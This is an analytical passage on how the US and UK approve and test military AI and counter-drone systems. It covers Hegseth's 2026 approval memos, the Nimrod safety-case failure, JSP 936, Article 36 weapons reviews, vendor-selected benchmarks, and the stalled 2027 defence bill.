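Hegseth's most far-reaching changes to approvals cover defences against drones. A memo signed on 28 September 2026 tells approving officials to use tests, safety findings and other documents that another service or agency has already produced, according to ExecutiveGov. A service may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. If tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, officials must issue a temporary or conditional approval while the remaining paperwork continues.

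Reusing test results makes sense to the extent that the new conditions match the old ones. A radio jammer tested at a desert base may interfere with very different equipment beside a city airport, even though the system is the same and both uses could be described as "base defence". The task force in charge of these defences adopted standard testing guidelines in March, which should at least make results from different services easier to compare.

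The memo also requires anyone who rejects a request to sign an explanation and send it to the task force. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that a version dated 5 November requires officials to record every delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". This corrects a bias toward delay, which used to have few consequences for the approving office. But it may also create a bias toward approval, because a busy official with doubtful evidence will tend to approve if only refusal requires a signed explanation. Recording the expected harm from both choices in the same form would be fairer.

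### Fourteen deaths and a signed safety case

Cutting an independent office makes mistakes easier to miss, but keeping one does not ensure that anyone checks the evidence. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a four-engined reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) concluded that fuel had probably leaked and ignited on a very hot air duct. Design changes had created the danger years earlier.

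The Nimrod had a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety. BAE Systems, the aircraft's maker, began it in 2001 and passed it to a Ministry of Defence project team in 2004. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave thought a competent safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the accident.

BAE left about 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and the hot duct was in both groups. According to the review, BAE's representatives gave the impression at the handover meetings that the work was complete, and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. The project team had given the task to a fairly junior person and did not read the reports carefully. The team later rated the risk from the duct as tolerable. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to a crucial meeting and approved the work without having read BAE's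 reports.

An outsider would have seen a maker, a customer and an independent adviser all agree, but the adviser's agreement was worth nothing as evidence because it would have been the same whatever the reports contained. All three also assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. This mechanism differs from the shared programming errors that Knight and Leveson found, but it also makes a count of approvals overstate the evidence for safety.

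QinetiQ's case shows that formal independence is not enough. The project team was its customer, and QinetiQ never properly established what its role was. An adviser in that position gains little from finding a fault that disrupts the customer's schedule. Haddon-Cave also blamed years of cuts and reorganisation at the ministry, which had put financial targets ahead of airworthiness.

The ministry responded by creating the Military Aviation Authority in 2010 to regulate military flying separately from the people who buy and operate the aircraft. Haddon-Cave also wanted safety cases to be shorter and written by people who knew the equipment. The reviewer of a target recogniser should be able to name the evidence that would have led them to refuse approval, and show which of the developer's claims they checked themselves.

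### Britain's rules for defence AI

Britain's current rules are in Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024. It covers AI throughout defence, from office software to weapons, including targeting tools that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. Teams must consider safety, ethics, data and human control from the first plans until a system leaves service. They must verify and validate both the model and the system around it.

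Each major defence organisation appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer to make sure its projects follow the rules, and riskier projects need approval at a higher level. This makes a named person responsible, whereas in the American system it is hard to tell who is. But the officer belongs to the organisation that wants the AI, much as the Nimrod project team belonged to the ministry that wanted the aircraft.

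Britain has no counterpart to DOT&E, which must by law report test results to Congress. The public may therefore learn even less about how a British targeting tool performed than about Maven, even though the British tool may fall more clearly under the rules. Combining the scope of the British rules with the original American reporting arrangements would give better protection than either country has now.

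### What a lawyer needs from a tester

States that have joined the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, including Britain, must also review whether a new weapon is lawful when they develop or acquire it, under Article 36. The United States has not joined the protocol but carries out similar reviews as a matter of policy. Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary review before formal development and a complete one before fielding.

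Reviewers check whether a treaty specifically bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether users can direct it at a particular military target. The answer to the last question depends on measurements. A lawyer reviewing a munition that recognises radar vehicles needs to know how often it mistakes a lorry for one, how far from the target it lands, and in what terrain the testers measured both.

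Suppose 95% of the vehicles a weapon selects in open desert are military, but only 60% in towns. A lawyer who saw only the average might conclude that the weapon is acceptable everywhere or nowhere. With separate results, the lawyer can approve it for the desert and forbid its use in towns. If nobody has tested it in towns, the lawyer has no basis for approving it there. The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2006 guide to legal reviews of weapons includes data on accuracy and reliability in the material reviewers need.

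A retrained model may require a new legal review as well as new tests. The directive expects reviews of modifications, but a lawyer can hardly tell from a description of the retraining whether the error rate has changed. A targeting platform may not get a weapons review if officials decide that it is neither a weapon nor a means of warfare. Lawyers may then advise on individual strikes proposed by software that no one has reviewed.

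Hegseth's September memo sets a goal of completing legal reviews of drone defences within ten days after the necessary information arrives. That may be long enough to read a good test report, but not to commission a missing trial, so it matters a lot whether lawyers can refuse to start the ten-day period when the evidence is incomplete. Under the corrected version of the memo, finished reviews go to the department's general counsel through the legal adviser of the counter-drone task force. Vincent reports that in an earlier version they went through a deputy general counsel. The adviser only forwards reviews that others have completed, but works for the task force, whose mission is to field these systems quickly.

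### Renting the benchmark

A legal reviewer or commander who asks how well a language model performs will often get the vendor's figures. War on the Rocks calls this the "rent-a-bench" model, because the department owns neither the tests nor the means to run them. Even accurate figures can mislead, because the vendor chooses which ones to show.

Imagine two equally good models that a vendor compares on 20 independent benchmarks. If each benchmark has a 5% chance of showing an impressive win for the vendor's model by luck alone, the chance of at least one such win is

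1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or 64%. The vendor can then report the win truthfully and leave out the other 19 results. It can also use settings that suit its model.

The choice of task affects test results even when chance plays no part. War on the Rocks reports that leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions on HalluLens, a benchmark for made-up answers, and invented details about things that don't exist up to 94% of the time. Such figures date quickly, and they don't measure how often a model misreads a report about a bridge in Iran. Measuring that would require a test on similar reports, with answers that someone has checked.

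The department may not have the right to use its own data for such a test because, according to War on the Rocks, its contracts often fail to secure rights to the data that its operations generate. A contract could give testers those rights, along with access to the exact model, its settings and all results, including the bad ones. The June memorandum tells agencies to ensure that no company can materially change a model they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval, which would at least let testers know when a vendor had replaced the version they tested.

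Vendors can also act as a check, but a government can't rely on them to do so. Anthropic refused to let the department use its models in fully autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance, and the department declared the company a supply-chain risk. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the department now wants vendors to accept "any lawful use". Officials argue that elected governments, not companies, should decide how to use military tools. The argument is strong, but it leaves the department responsible for finding out whether a model is fit for a use its maker considers unsafe.

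### The 2027 defence bill

Congress could restore some independence or reduce it further. The Senate committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own authority for operational tests, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Hegseth is pursuing a similar command without waiting for the bill. Under his plan, a joint task force would handle operational testing, training and deployment.

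Combining these jobs should get faults fixed faster, as it did when soldiers and engineers worked side by side on Maven. But a commander who has promised to deploy a drone by a certain date would also be in charge of the test that might prevent its deployment. DOT&E could act as a check on the commander if the drone were on its oversight list and the office had enough staff to attend the test.

The House passed its version of the bill by 216 votes to 212 in July, but the Senate version failed to get the votes it needed to reach the floor, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Committee staff were negotiating a compromise in November. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that support in Congress for the new command looked weak by early December. If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, both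 bills expire and committees under Democratic control will start again. Adam Smith, who is in line to lead the House committee, has promised closer oversight of the department and more public testimony from its senior officials.
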